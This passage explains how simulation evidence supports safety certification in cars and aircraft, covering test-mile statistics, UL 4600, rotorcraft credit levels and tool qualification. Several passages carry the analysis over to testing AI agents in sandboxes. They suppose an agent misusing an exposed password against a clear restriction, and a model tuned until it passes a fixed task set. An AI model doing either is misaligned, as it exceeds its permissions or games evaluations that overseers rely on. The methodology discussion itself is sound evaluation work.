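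Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the rule to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Dividing 3 by a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gave them about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. If nobody died, the developer could say with 95 percent confidence that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers, but showing that they were safer would take longer.

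In *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) and related posts, Koopman, Kane and Black calculate that it would take 255 million miles of testing without a death to show a fatality rate no higher than the 2016 rate of 1.18 per 100 million miles. One death during the test would raise the requirement to 403 million miles, and two would raise it to 535 million. A death still counts after developers fix the software, because the fix may introduce a new fault. If road testing is the only evidence, the mile count has to restart from zero after every fix.

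The assumption of independence is also doubtful. All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so they share its defects, and many of them can meet the same unusual situation at once. Koopman and his co-authors give the example of Halloween, when many pedestrians wear costumes that make them hard to recognize as pedestrians. A fleet could drive for eleven months without an accident and then have several in one evening.

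Developers turn to simulation because it covers long distances quickly and puts no one at risk. Ten thousand simulated cars, each averaging 25 miles per hour, would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days, and developers could repeat those miles after every software change.

### Why simulated miles do not add to real ones

Suppose a developer has driven 10 million real miles and 990 million simulated miles, all without a death. Counting all billion miles equally gives an apparent upper limit of 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, far below the rate for human drivers. But suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of event that kills someone once in every 20 million real miles. That hazard alone would make the cars more than four times as deadly as human drivers. It could never appear in the simulated miles, and there is a 61 percent chance that it would not appear in the 10 million real miles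 either.

The sum is valid only if the simulated and real death rates are the same, which is what the developer was supposed to show. Without that assumption, the 10 million real miles support only the claim that the death rate is below about 30 per 100 million miles.

ISO's 2019 text still allows simulated kilometres to replace some real driving. The developer can set an acceptable split between the two before testing starts, which at least prevents anyone from choosing it after seeing the results. But the annex gives no formula for how many simulated kilometres count as one real kilometre.

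Betschinske and colleagues, funded by the car supplier Continental, assessed ten ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none could replace it fully. They rated virtual road testing well on whether developers can calculate its effect but poorly on readiness for use, and judged that it requires detailed knowledge of the system's internals. They acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement.

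It is sounder to combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying than by adding. The rate of a hazardous behaviour equals how often its trigger occurs multiplied by how likely the system is to misbehave when it does. Developers can measure how often the trigger occurs on real roads, and use a track or simulator to estimate the system's response. Koopman and his co-authors make the related point that simulation doesn't reduce the miles needed to discover rare events, but it lets ordinary cars with human drivers collect many of those miles.

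The same calculation would work for an AI agent. Suppose records from real jobs show, with 95 percent confidence, that an agent comes across an exposed password in at most 2 of every 1,000 jobs. If the agent then finds a planted password in each of 300 sandbox runs and never misuses it, the chance of misuse after such a discovery is below 1 percent, also with 95 percent confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives at most 2 misuses in 100,000 jobs. Confidence in that result is at least 90 percent, because the two 5 percent chances of error add up to at most 10 percent. The calculation assumes that the agent treats a real password as it treats a planted one, but the assumption is explicit, so testers can check it.

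Simulation can also help set the validation target. In the 2019 text's braking example, a false alarm causes harm only if the car behind fails to stop. A simulation draws the gap between the cars and the second driver's reaction time from known distributions, repeats the event many times, and counts the collisions. Suppose the acceptance criterion allows one rear-end collision per 10 million kilometres, and one false alarm in ten causes a collision in the simulation. The system may then brake falsely once per million kilometres. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 3 million kilometres of driving, instead of the 30 million needed to test the collision rate directly.

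A model of how quickly people react cuts the required test driving by nine-tenths, because it implies that only one false alarm in ten causes a collision. If real drivers are less attentive and the figure is one in five, the target is twice as lenient as it should be. The car could then pass a real road test and still be too dangerous, because the pass mark was calculated from a faulty simulation.

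### UL 4600 asks for an argument

Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes UL 4600 as a standard for the quality of the safety argument. The standard does not supply a test to pass. Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who was its principal technical contributor, told the magazine, "We're not standardizing the product." According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, a safety case may include conformance to ISO 26262 or ISO/PAS 21448 as evidence, but doesn't have to.

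The standard keeps developers from leaving out awkward subjects by listing topics, called prompt elements, that they must consider. UL (2023) gives snow as an example. A developer may exclude snow from the conditions in which a car is designed to operate, but unforecast snow may still fall during a trip. The safety case therefore has to argue that the car can stop safely in its lane and that such stops will be rare enough for the added risk to be acceptable. Developers are also expected to add topics missing from the lists.

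UL says that UL 4600 covers simulation models that may be inaccurate or incomplete. In an article on driverless trucks, ULSE, the organisation that publishes the standard, says that a fleet's safety case contains answers to thousands of questions, such as what happens if mud covers a sensor. Each answer should state the test, simulation or field evidence that supports it and the remaining risk. The delivery company Gatik bases its safety case on UL 4600. A bill in the US Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require manufacturers of driverless trucks to show in a safety case that their vehicles are at least as safe as conventional ones.

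Koopman writes that when a safety case relies on simulation, the simulator must be accurate in the respects that matter to that case, and the developer may need to write the simulator's code to a safety-critical software standard. Koopman and colleagues argue that even with a perfect simulator, developers would still have to decide which events to simulate.

Records of human crashes are an obvious source of scenarios, but relying on them alone is misleading because an automated car may fail in situations that people handle well. Koopman and his co-authors imagine an emergency braking system that works poorly on tight curves. Human drivers usually slow down for such curves, so the problem doesn't show up in crash records. An automated car that takes the curves faster would encounter it.

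Simulating many combinations of conditions does not solve this either. Koopman and his co-authors distinguish corner cases from edge cases. A corner case combines ordinary conditions, such as ice, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the road. An edge case is a rare situation that needs special design work, though it may look unremarkable to a person. For example, a light haze could make the car's perception fail. A simulator can run many corner cases, but it will reveal the haze problem only if somebody has modelled both the haze and its effect on the sensor.

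If engineers run the same scenarios and fix bugs until everything passes, they have removed the bugs those scenarios can expose, but slightly different scenarios may still expose others. Evaluators of AI agents face the same risk when a developer adjusts a model until it passes a fixed set of tasks. Results on new tasks would then be much better evidence than another perfect score on the old ones.

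For these reasons, experience on the road has to feed back into the simulation. *Safety Case Considerations For Scenario-Based Assurance* (Koopman, 2023) recommends tracking how often surprises occur as a rough guide to how many unsafe conditions remain unknown. If test cars encounter a new kind of surprise every thousand miles, month after month, the simulator is probably still missing a great deal. A falling rate is more encouraging, unless the cars have just been driving the same streets.

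*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) proposes using UL 4600 for the structure of claims and evidence, and the more prescriptive ISO/TS 5083 for risk criteria, validation metrics and layers of testing. This makes sense because UL 4600 leaves the numbers to the developer, but ISO/TS 5083 may not settle them either. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft of it suggested that cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a person need about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems. That amount is a convention and isn't calculated from the probability of rare events.

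The main weakness of an argument-based standard is that a skilful writer may make a poor case look good. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that the assessor can come from inside the company. The assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team assess the technical substance. The developer doesn't have to publish the case, so an outsider may learn that a company conforms to UL 4600 without being able to see how it justified its simulations.

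### Waymo's simulated collisions and its record on the road

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published one of its simulation methods in some detail. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on how simulation differs from reality, cites the method as one that connects scenarios and acceptance criteria to a defined objective.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes tests that cover only conflicts that another road user starts and that call for urgent evasive action, such as a car pulling out in front of Waymo's taxi. Waymo takes the scenarios from human crash data, its own test driving and its engineers' knowledge of the system, which partly answers Koopman's objection to relying on human crashes alone. It then runs them in simulation, using sensor data that is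 either simulated or recorded on a test track or public roads. It compares the results with a model of how an unimpaired human driver who is already watching the danger would respond. This is a demanding benchmark, since many real drivers are tired, drunk or looking at their phones.

Waymo has also analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles on the road through June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so that many miles can support a firm conclusion about them. For deaths, the mileage only roughly equals the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, which assumes that no deaths occur and that the system stays the same throughout.

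The road record is better evidence of the cars' safety than any simulation, but it does not by itself show that Waymo's simulator is accurate. Showing that would require comparing the simulator's predictions for a type of conflict with the outcomes of the same type of conflict on the road.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Even in a highly accurate simulator, tests of how a car responds to other drivers' sudden mistakes would not have exposed this behaviour, because Waymo's cars created the danger.

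### The two road standards beside DO-178C

| | DO-178C | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What simulation may show | That requirements and design are correct on named points, plus part of what tests of the code would show | How the car behaves in known hazardous scenarios, where new ones may lie, and part of the residual risk | Any claim for which the safety case justifies using simulation |
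| What must be real | The compiled code and, for some objectives, the target computer | Data on how often scenarios occur in traffic, and monitoring after release | No fixed list, but the argument must deal with the simulator's errors and omissions |
| Who judges | The certification authority | The developer's release review, and any authority that examines it | An independent assessor, who may work for the developer |

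Neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600 sets a minimum number of real-world test miles. In the European Union, the approval regulation sets the minimum amount of physical testing.

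## Degrees of credit, from rehearsing a test to replacing it

A simulation can help a test pilot rehearse a flight or replace the flight altogether. The clearest published scale between those two uses comes from Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation (RoCS), an EU-funded research project on helicopters and tiltrotors. The Politecnico di Milano led the project with British, Dutch and German partners, and EASA reviewed its findings. Padfield and colleagues wrote the project's guidelines as a starting point for an official means of compliance, so applicants don't have to follow them.

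European helicopter rules already allow for simulation, since an applicant must prove compliance either by testing the aircraft or by "calculations based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". The FAA counts flight simulation as a calculation. Neither authority's wording explains how to show equal accuracy in conditions where there are no test results, and much of the RoCS work consists of attempts to find a way.

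### Four levels of influence

Padfield and colleagues use "influence" to mean how much a certification decision relies on simulation. At the lowest level, de-risking, the applicant uses a simulator to practise test procedures and look for hazards. For example, pilots might rehearse responding to an engine failure during take-off from a confined site, sometimes using deliberately poor technique. Real flights still supply all the evidence of compliance. According to *Case Studies to Illustrate the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process*, by van 't Hoff, White and colleagues, the authority therefore need not be involved in the simulation.

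In critical point analysis, engineers simulate many combinations of speed, altitude, loading and wind, and pick the worst ones for test pilots to fly. The flights still provide the proof, but the pilots don't fly the conditions that looked harmless in the simulator. If the simulator ranks the conditions wrongly, every flight can go well without testing the worst case.

With partial credit, simulation replaces some of the certification flights for a requirement. For example, the rules for flying on instruments limit how long a helicopter may keep oscillating after a disturbance. An applicant might test this in flight at low and medium altitudes and in simulation at higher ones, with simulation covering half of all the speeds and altitudes.

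With full credit, simulation replaces all the certification flights for one requirement, but engineers still need data from some real flights to validate the simulator. The applicant chooses a target level of credit at the start, and the final assessment of the simulator may raise or lower it.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), voluntary guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adapted the scale for automated driving. It states that at the de-risking level "No certification credit is obtained". A developer who uses a sandbox only to find an AI agent's faults before a supervised trial would also be at this level. At full credit, simulation replaces physical testing. The regulation does not allow testing to rely on simulation alone, so a manufacturer could receive full credit only on individual requirements.

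### Four domains and the distance between them

How hard a simulation is to justify depends on both its influence and how far its predictions go beyond the test data. If pilots have flown a helicopter at 4,000 and 6,000 feet, predicting its behaviour at 5,000 feet is fairly safe, but predicting it at 12,000 feet is much less so. Padfield and colleagues describe this difference with four domains, each a range of flight conditions and aircraft configurations.

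The domain of prediction contains all the conditions for which the applicant wants to use the simulator's results. The domain of validation contains the conditions in which engineers have compared the simulator with test data and found the agreement good enough. They interpolate between the tested points. The domain of physical reality contains the conditions in which the model's approximations hold. For example, a rotor model that assumes smooth airflow over the blades leaves this domain when the blades stall. The domain of extrapolation is the part of the domain of prediction that lies outside the domain of validation but inside the domain of physical reality.

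Ideally, every prediction would fall within the domain of validation, and all of that domain would fall within physical reality. But engineers rarely know exactly where their approximations stop holding, though they can sometimes estimate it by comparing the model with a more detailed one. Parts of a model also have their own domains. Wind tunnel tests may cover every angle at which air can meet a helicopter's tail, but even if each part of the model is accurate, small errors can combine to make the model of the whole helicopter inaccurate.

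Predictability, the second axis of the RoCS scale, describes where the predictions fall:

- In full interpolation, all of them lie inside the domain of validation.
- Limited extrapolation goes a little beyond it, about as far as existing helicopter guidance already allows.
- Extensive extrapolation goes further than that guidance, or covers a significant change in design.
- In full extrapolation, every simulated test lies outside the domain of validation, so engineers cannot compare the complete model with flight data at any of them.

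These levels are a rough guide to trustworthiness. Padfield and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating slightly outside the domain of validation may be no riskier than interpolating across a wide gap between two tested points inside it. They recommend closer scrutiny where the physics changes abruptly between the tested conditions and the predicted one.

They combine the two axes in a matrix and suggest how much confidence each cell needs. Their measure is the confidence ratio:

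CR = M / U

M is the margin between the predicted performance and the limit, and U is the uncertainty in the prediction. If a simulator predicts that a pilot will have 10 percent of the pedal travel left, with an uncertainty of 5 percent of the travel, the ratio M/U is 2. If the ratio is below 1, the true value could be on the wrong side of the limit. The table cells below give the lowest suggested ratio for each combination.

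| Influence | Full interpolation | Limited extrapolation | Extensive extrapolation | Full extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-risking | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Critical point analysis | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Partial credit | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Full credit | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.4 |

Padfield and colleagues stress that the numbers are illustrative and that no rigorous theory supports them. For now, an applicant would have to negotiate the actual values with the authority.

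### A helicopter hovering in wind

The guidelines use the example of a helicopter hovering near the ground in wind. Its tail rotor keeps the fuselage from spinning, and the pilot controls the tail rotor's thrust with pedals. In a strong wind from certain directions, the pedals may reach the end of their travel, and the pilot can lose control. Thin air at high altitude makes this more likely. The rules require the applicant to show that the pilot can keep control in winds of at least 17 knots from every direction, with the worst weight, balance and rotor speed, up to the highest altitude at which the helicopter may take off and land.

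Pilots usually test this in calm air by flying sideways or backwards along a runway beside a pace car, so that the helicopter's speed stands in for the wind. To test at high altitudes, they have to take the helicopter to a high site, which is slow and expensive. The tests are also dangerous because the helicopter flies low and slowly, close to the limits of control.

Van 't Hoff and his co-authors worked through the case with flight data and a simulation model of the AW109 Trekker, a light helicopter made by Leonardo. Their imaginary applicant flies tests up to 7,000 feet and uses simulation up to 12,000. Existing FAA guidance allows extrapolation by only 2,000 feet, so extrapolating by 5,000 counts as extensive. Since the applicant plans no controllability flights at the highest altitude, the influence level is full credit. For extensive extrapolation with full credit, the matrix requires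 a confidence ratio of at least 1.25.

For a hover in a 20-knot side wind at 12,000 feet, van 't Hoff and colleagues put the uncertainty in the model itself at 4.1 percent of total pedal travel. A ratio of 1.25 would require a predicted margin of at least 5.1 percent, and more once the uncertainties in the input data and the numerical method are included. An applicant without that much margin could certify the helicopter for a lower take-off weight, or fly more tests at higher altitudes to reduce the uncertainty.

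The 4.1 percent figure favors the imaginary applicant because it relies on data the applicant would not have had. The flight data from below 7,000 feet were too sparse to justify a trend, so the team also used data from higher flights. The exercise shows how to do the calculation, but not that an applicant with only the lower flights could extrapolate safely.

The team also had test pilots fly the simulated Trekker in two ways. One copied the usual test, which is flown beside a pace car. In the other, the pilot hovered over a marked spot in a simulated wind, which is closer to what pilots do in service. The simulated aerodynamics were the same in both. With a 30-knot wind from behind and to the left, the pilot in the pace-car version met the tighter of two sets of limits for heading and speed. When hovering over the spot, the same pilot worked harder and met only the looser limits for heading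 and position.

So the physical test that a simulation replaces may itself be an imperfect substitute for actual service. *Challenges and Opportunities Offered by Flight Certification of Rotorcraft by Simulation* (Quaranta, van't Hoff and colleagues, 2021) describes flight testing as another form of simulation, because test pilots also try to reproduce situations that may arise later. A simulator that agreed perfectly with the pace-car test would be just as lenient.

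### Influence and consequence in NASA's standard

Under NASA's current *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024), the effort engineers put into checking a simulation depends on how much it influences a decision and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

Ciuffo and colleagues reproduce both scales from the 2016 edition, with some adaptation for cars. Influence depends on what other evidence the decision-makers have. It is "controlling" if they have no test data on the real system or a similar one and no other analysis. It is "moderate" if, for example, they have limited data on the real system and ample data on similar ones. It is "negligible" if they have ample test data on the real system in its real environment. The consequence scale runs from inconsequential to permanent disability or death, with parallel descriptions for damage to goods and disruption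 of operations.

Plotting the two scales against each other gives a chart with red, yellow and green areas. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a vendor's guide, engineers must apply the 2024 edition in the red area and may choose whether to apply it in the yellow area. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that a driving simulator in the red area should have a full credibility assessment, and that the authority should decide whether one is needed in the yellow area.

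The million simulated pedestrian crossings would be in the red area if the manufacturer had no other evidence, since a wrong decision could kill someone. As the manufacturer ran more track tests, the simulation's influence would fall, but the possible consequence would stay the same.

The RoCS team therefore bases "influence" on which flights the simulation replaces, whereas NASA bases it on what else the decision-makers know. A simulation that replaced every certification flight for one requirement would have the highest influence under RoCS, but its influence could be lower under NASA's definition if the manufacturer had ample data from similar helicopters. The RoCS matrix also has no axis for consequences, which assessors consider separately when they judge credibility.

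Under NASA's method, a simulation has controlling influence when there is no real data, so the simulations that deserve the most scrutiny are the hardest to validate.

### Tests too dangerous to fly

In AC 25-7D (2018), its flight-test guide for large aeroplanes, the FAA prefers flight tests but accepts that simulation may replace them in certain situations. One is when a flight would be too risky even after the applicant has tried to reduce the danger, for instance by practising a landing in the air at a safe altitude. Another is when the necessary conditions are too hard to obtain, such as a system failure in a very strong crosswind, or a flight at the minimum permitted weight when the test equipment makes the aeroplane too heavy. Simulation may also supplement a reasonably broad programme of flights, or show that a result is repeatable or holds for a range of pilots.

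In all these cases, the simulator must be of a suitable type and the applicant must validate it with flight data for the conditions of interest. The FAA does not require data from the exact conditions, since the difficulty of getting such data may be the reason for simulating. The closer the aeroplane comes to failing the requirement, the more accurate the simulation has to be. If the outcome depends on how a pilot reacts, a human pilot should fly the simulation, with controls, displays and other cues much like the real ones.

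Leonardo obtained credit for a helicopter test of this kind. If the engines fail, the pilot can descend with the rotor turning freely in the airflow and use its stored energy to soften the landing. Certification previously required a real touchdown with the engines off. For the AW189, Leonardo used a mathematical model, flight-test data and trials in its own simulator to validate a procedure that did not require this touchdown. EASA accepted the procedure in 2013 and the FAA in 2014, according to Leonardo Helicopters' *Certification by simulation*. The company has since used simulation in certifying other models, including the AW169, for which it studied loss of tail-rotor effectiveness.

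The practice has nevertheless spread slowly. Andrea Ragazzi, who leads aircraft modelling and simulation at Leonardo Helicopters, attributes this to regulators' need for confidence that a model represents the real world. Ragazzi says common procedures that are less dangerous to test, such as controlling a helicopter at low speed, need more validation. Credit therefore depends partly on how dangerous the real test is. An authority may accept a simulation of an engine-off landing because the real test could injure the crew, but refuse an equally accurate simulation of a manoeuvre that pilots can fly safely.

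The RoCS team expects large savings, with certification costs falling by as much as 88 percent, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*.

### How 100 landings support a claim of one in a million

Automatic landing is the most useful precedent because applicants use simulation to support claims about events too rare to observe in any test programme. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) sets limits on where and how an aircraft may touch down. It also gives acceptable probabilities of exceeding them, both when all conditions vary as they would in service and when one condition stays at its worst value.

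| Event | All conditions vary | One condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in a million (beyond 823 m) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load above the structural limit | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
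| Wingtip, engine housing or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

By the 3/n rule, an applicant would need about 3 million landings without an early touchdown to show with 95 percent confidence that the probability of one is below one in a million. Flight-test programmes have typically included 100 landings. If testers recorded only whether each landing was within the limits, 100 good landings would show only that the failure rate is below 3 percent, at the same confidence.

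Engineers fill the gap by simulating landings with the Monte Carlo method, the same repeated random sampling that gave the collision rate in the false-braking example. For each landing, the program randomly chooses the wind, turbulence, weight, balance, radio guidance errors and small equipment faults. After millions of runs, engineers can count the landings outside the limits.

The 100 real landings are used to validate the simulation. Each one gives a measured touchdown point, speed and load, which engineers can compare with a simulated landing in the same wind. These measurements are much more informative than a pass result alone. EASA also publishes wind and turbulence models that applicants may use. The flights should include steady winds at the limit for which the applicant wants approval. If those winds don't occur during testing, EASA may accept at least four landings in winds of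 80 percent of the limit or more, provided that the flights show comfortable margins, match the simulation well and use close to the worst-case aircraft loading. The simulation must then show that some margin remains at the full limit.

Even so, the flight data alone fall far short of supporting the claim. If touchdown distances followed a bell curve, the longest of 100 landings would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations beyond the average, and a one-in-a-million landing would be about 4.75 beyond it. Estimates beyond the range of the flight data depend on the simulator and the assumed distribution of winds. The method is reasonable because engineers understand the physics well and can measure the main inputs. It would be much weaker for a system that might do something entirely different in one landing out of 100,000.

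EASA limits extrapolation more tightly when it comes to high airports, where thinner air changes how an aircraft flies. An applicant who has demonstrated landings at 5,000 feet may use simulation to obtain approval for 8,000. From 7,000 feet the approval can reach 9,000, and from 9,000 it can reach 10,000. At 11,000 feet and above, simulation earns no credit. All the published values fit one formula:

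approved elevation = (flight-tested elevation + 11,000 feet) / 2

Simulation can thus take the applicant halfway from the elevation of the highest flight test to 11,000 feet. The applicant should typically make 10 to 15 landings at the tested elevation to validate the simulator, then simulate a range of temperatures, pressures and winds at the higher one. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems* has a similar chart. An aeroplane that had landed automatically at 7,000 feet could gain 2,000 feet from simulation. Existing guidance allows the same amount in the helicopter example, but the imaginary applicant wanted 5,000 feet.

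### Finding a failure and claiming that there are none

De-risking can begin with an unvalidated simulator because it relies on the failures found in simulation. If a simulated helicopter spins out of control in a certain wind, engineers can look for the cause in the model, compare the result with wind-tunnel data or approach that condition cautiously in flight. They only need to find out whether the simulator is right about that one condition. An applicant for full credit relies on the absence of failures, so the simulator has to be right about every condition the claim covers.

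Suppose engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new helicopter has a control problem in strong side winds. Their simulator would show the problem half of the time if it exists and 5 percent of the time if it doesn't. If the problem appears in the simulation, the chance that it is real rises to about 53 percent. If it doesn't appear, the chance falls only to about 5.5 percent.

This conclusion depends on the simulator missing problems more often than it invents them. If it showed a problem half the time whether or not there was one, neither a failure nor a clean result would be evidence of anything. Before the simulator is validated, nobody knows how often it makes either error. Engineers can still investigate a reported failure, but a clean result gives them nothing specific to check.

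A pilot could fly the simulated Trekker in a 40-knot wind from the left without reaching the limits of the controls or working excessively hard. The real helicopter has handling limits in winds from the left and behind that the model could not reproduce, and van 't Hoff and colleagues call 40 knots from the left excessive. Anyone who treated the simulated flight as proof would have approved a wind that the real aircraft may not handle safely.

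There were also signs of errors in the other direction. The pilot felt strong sideways forces when the helicopter turned and vertical motion when it slipped sideways, and expected neither from a Trekker. The team suspected the part of the model that represents how the rotor's airflow affects the fuselage. When they switched it off in a 10-knot wind, the pilot's rating improved from 4 to 3 on a scale where lower is better. That doesn't settle which version is more accurate, but it suggests that some of the difficulty came from the simulator rather than the helicopter.

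False alarms can also lead engineers to redesign a part that works or impose a limit that pilots don't need. These mistakes are usually less serious than missing a hazard, but Van 't Hoff and colleagues warn that a simulator still needs validation even if it is made deliberately pessimistic so that anything that passes can be trusted. The applicant would have to show that the uncertainty in the prediction is no larger than the safety margin that the pessimism is supposed to provide.

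The same asymmetry applies to the agent that repairs a database backup. If it uses the exposed password in one of 300 runs, its developer has a reason to investigate even if nobody has compared the sandbox with a real company. The transcript may show that the agent ignored a clear restriction, or that a badly written message from the simulated colleague looked like permission. If the agent never uses the password, the developer needs evidence that the sandbox resembles the workplace before relying much on the 300 clean runs.

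## Qualifying the tools that produce and judge the results

The backup agent's 300 clean runs also depend on two programs that nobody has examined yet. The harness has to record every request the agent makes, and the grader has to detect any request that uses the exposed password. If the mock payment service crashes at the start of a run and writes no log, a grader that searches the log for the password will find nothing and report a pass, as it would for an agent that never used the password.

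Tool qualification starts with whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the product or hide one already there and, if so, whether anything else would catch it. *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013) warns that an undetected failure in test software could mask errors in the system under test.

### Three criteria and five levels

Under DO-178C, a tool has to provide at least as much confidence as the work it eliminates, reduces or automates. Holloway and Graydon quote the three criteria that help determine how much evidence this takes:

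- Criterion 1 applies to a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that it could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 applies to a tool that automates a check and could miss an error, if the applicant also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing a different check, or a development step that could affect the software.
- Criterion 3 applies to a tool that could miss an error within the scope of its intended use.

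For the bank limiter, the program that turns the diagram into code meets criterion 1. A program that checks whether the code follows the project's coding rules meets criterion 3. Another tool might prove that the limiter never divides by zero. Criterion 3 applies to it if the team uses the proof only in place of a reviewer's search for such divisions. The same tool falls under criterion 2 if the team also leaves out the code that would have handled a division by zero.

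The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from 5, the least demanding, to 1. The FAA sets out the combinations in its 2017 circular:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* why criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 at Levels A and B. DO-178C relies on several successive checks so that one can catch what another missed. An applicant who drops a check because of a tool's result therefore needs better grounds for trusting the tool.

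### What DO-330 asks for at each end

DO-330, the companion document on tools, lists the evidence for each level. Other industries can use it, provided they define their own criteria for choosing a level.

At TQL-5, the people who use the tool do nearly all the work. They write down what the project needs the tool to do, install it where it will run, and test that it does it. They also have to confirm that the written requirements cover everything they claim credit for. They record the tool's exact version and consider whether any known problems affect their use. The tool's developer doesn't have to supply any data, so a company can qualify a bought tool as a black box.

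The rules for a TQL-1 tool are much closer to those for Level A flight software. The tool needs several tiers of requirements, reviewed source code and tests that achieve modified condition/decision coverage. Testers must also exercise the outside components the tool relies on, such as file-management routines. By Holloway and Graydon's count, people independent of the developer must check 16 objectives at TQL-2 and another 11 at TQL-1. According to Pothon, qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as developing the flight software itself.

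For AI evaluations, the step from TQL-5 to TQL-4 matters most. TQL-4 requires a description of every function in the tool, including those the user doesn't need, and tests that cover the whole description. The description should also include the ways the tool can fail and how the tool responds to each, so that it doesn't produce a wrong output. If the payment-log grader had gone through this process, someone would have had to decide what it should do when the log is missing.

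An applicant qualifies a tool for one project at a time. The applicant can reuse the evidence unchanged on another project only if the tool's version, requirements and operating environment stay the same and the new project doesn't need a higher qualification level. If only the environment changes, such as when users move to a new workstation, they can usually assess the effect themselves.

### The rule in ISO 26262

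ISO 26262 sets out a two-step rule for qualifying tools in Part 8, clause 11. Ciuffo and colleagues summarise the rule and suggest it as one way to judge how critical a driving simulator is.

Engineers first assess the tool's impact. If a malfunction could neither introduce a fault into the product nor hide one, the tool gets tool confidence level 1 (TCL1) and needs no qualification. Otherwise, they judge how confident they are that the malfunction would be prevented or detected. High confidence also gives TCL1, medium confidence gives TCL2, and anything less gives TCL3. Despite the name, a higher level means that the tool needs more evidence, not that it has earned more trust. For TCL2 and TCL3, the amount of qualification depends on the integrity level of the software concerned, the standard's measure of how strictly engineers must develop it.

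For example, the program that checks whether the simulated car stopped before the pedestrian has an impact, because a bug could make it pass a near miss. If engineers also measure the gap between car and pedestrian in every run with separately written code, they may have good reason to expect to detect the bug, and TCL1 is defensible. If they remove the second measurement, the program moves to TCL3.

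Qualification can be fairly light. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes using an existing tool to look for violations of safety requirements in a driving system. The team treated the tool as a black box and validated it on a subset of the possible test cases. They argued that this subset was enough to show that the tool was accurate, which is true only if the untested cases are like the tested ones.

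*Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) offers a more systematic test suite for tools that prove properties of Simulink models, and presents it as a kind of qualification kit. The suite covers only basic features of the modelling language, but it tests precisely how each type of block handles numbers. An equivalent kit for a grader would be a set of transcripts for which people have already established the right verdict.

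### What UL 4600 adds for simulators and machine learning

UL 4600 requires a safety case to cover tool qualification. The standard's scope, as reproduced by the engineering reference service GlobalSpec, lists defects in tools, data processing and supporting infrastructure separately from inaccurate simulation models. A developer therefore can't establish a simulator's accuracy by showing that its code has no bugs.

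The scope also includes the effects of incorrect, incomplete or biased data, explicitly including data used to train machine-learning models. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* adds that the standard addresses the reliability of the hardware and software needed for machine learning. These items matter because a developer may use the same simulator to train a model and to test it. Suppose the model is a pedestrian detector and the simulator draws wet coats too brightly. The detector learns to rely on that brightness, and testing doesn't reveal the error because the test images have the same bright coats.

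A developer could classify the tools by ISO 26262's method and cite the result in a UL 4600 safety case. ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, covers how to show confidence in the frameworks and software tools used to build AI models, according to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*.

### A simulator can be correct and still be wrong about the world

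Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can brake at 7 m/s² on a dry road, and the simulator is specified to halve that deceleration in rain. Under constant braking, the stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, which gives 13.8 metres on a dry road and 27.6 metres on a wet one.

Ciuffo and colleagues list several ways to check a simulator's calculations. Engineers can compare the output with a known exact solution, such as this formula. They can also shorten the simulated time steps until the answer stops changing. A simulator that reports 27.6 metres would pass both checks. But if rain on the real road leaves only two-fifths of the dry grip, the car needs 34.4 metres to stop. It could hit a pedestrian whom the simulated car missed by several metres. Qualifying the simulator as a tool would not reveal this problem, because the simulator meets its specification.

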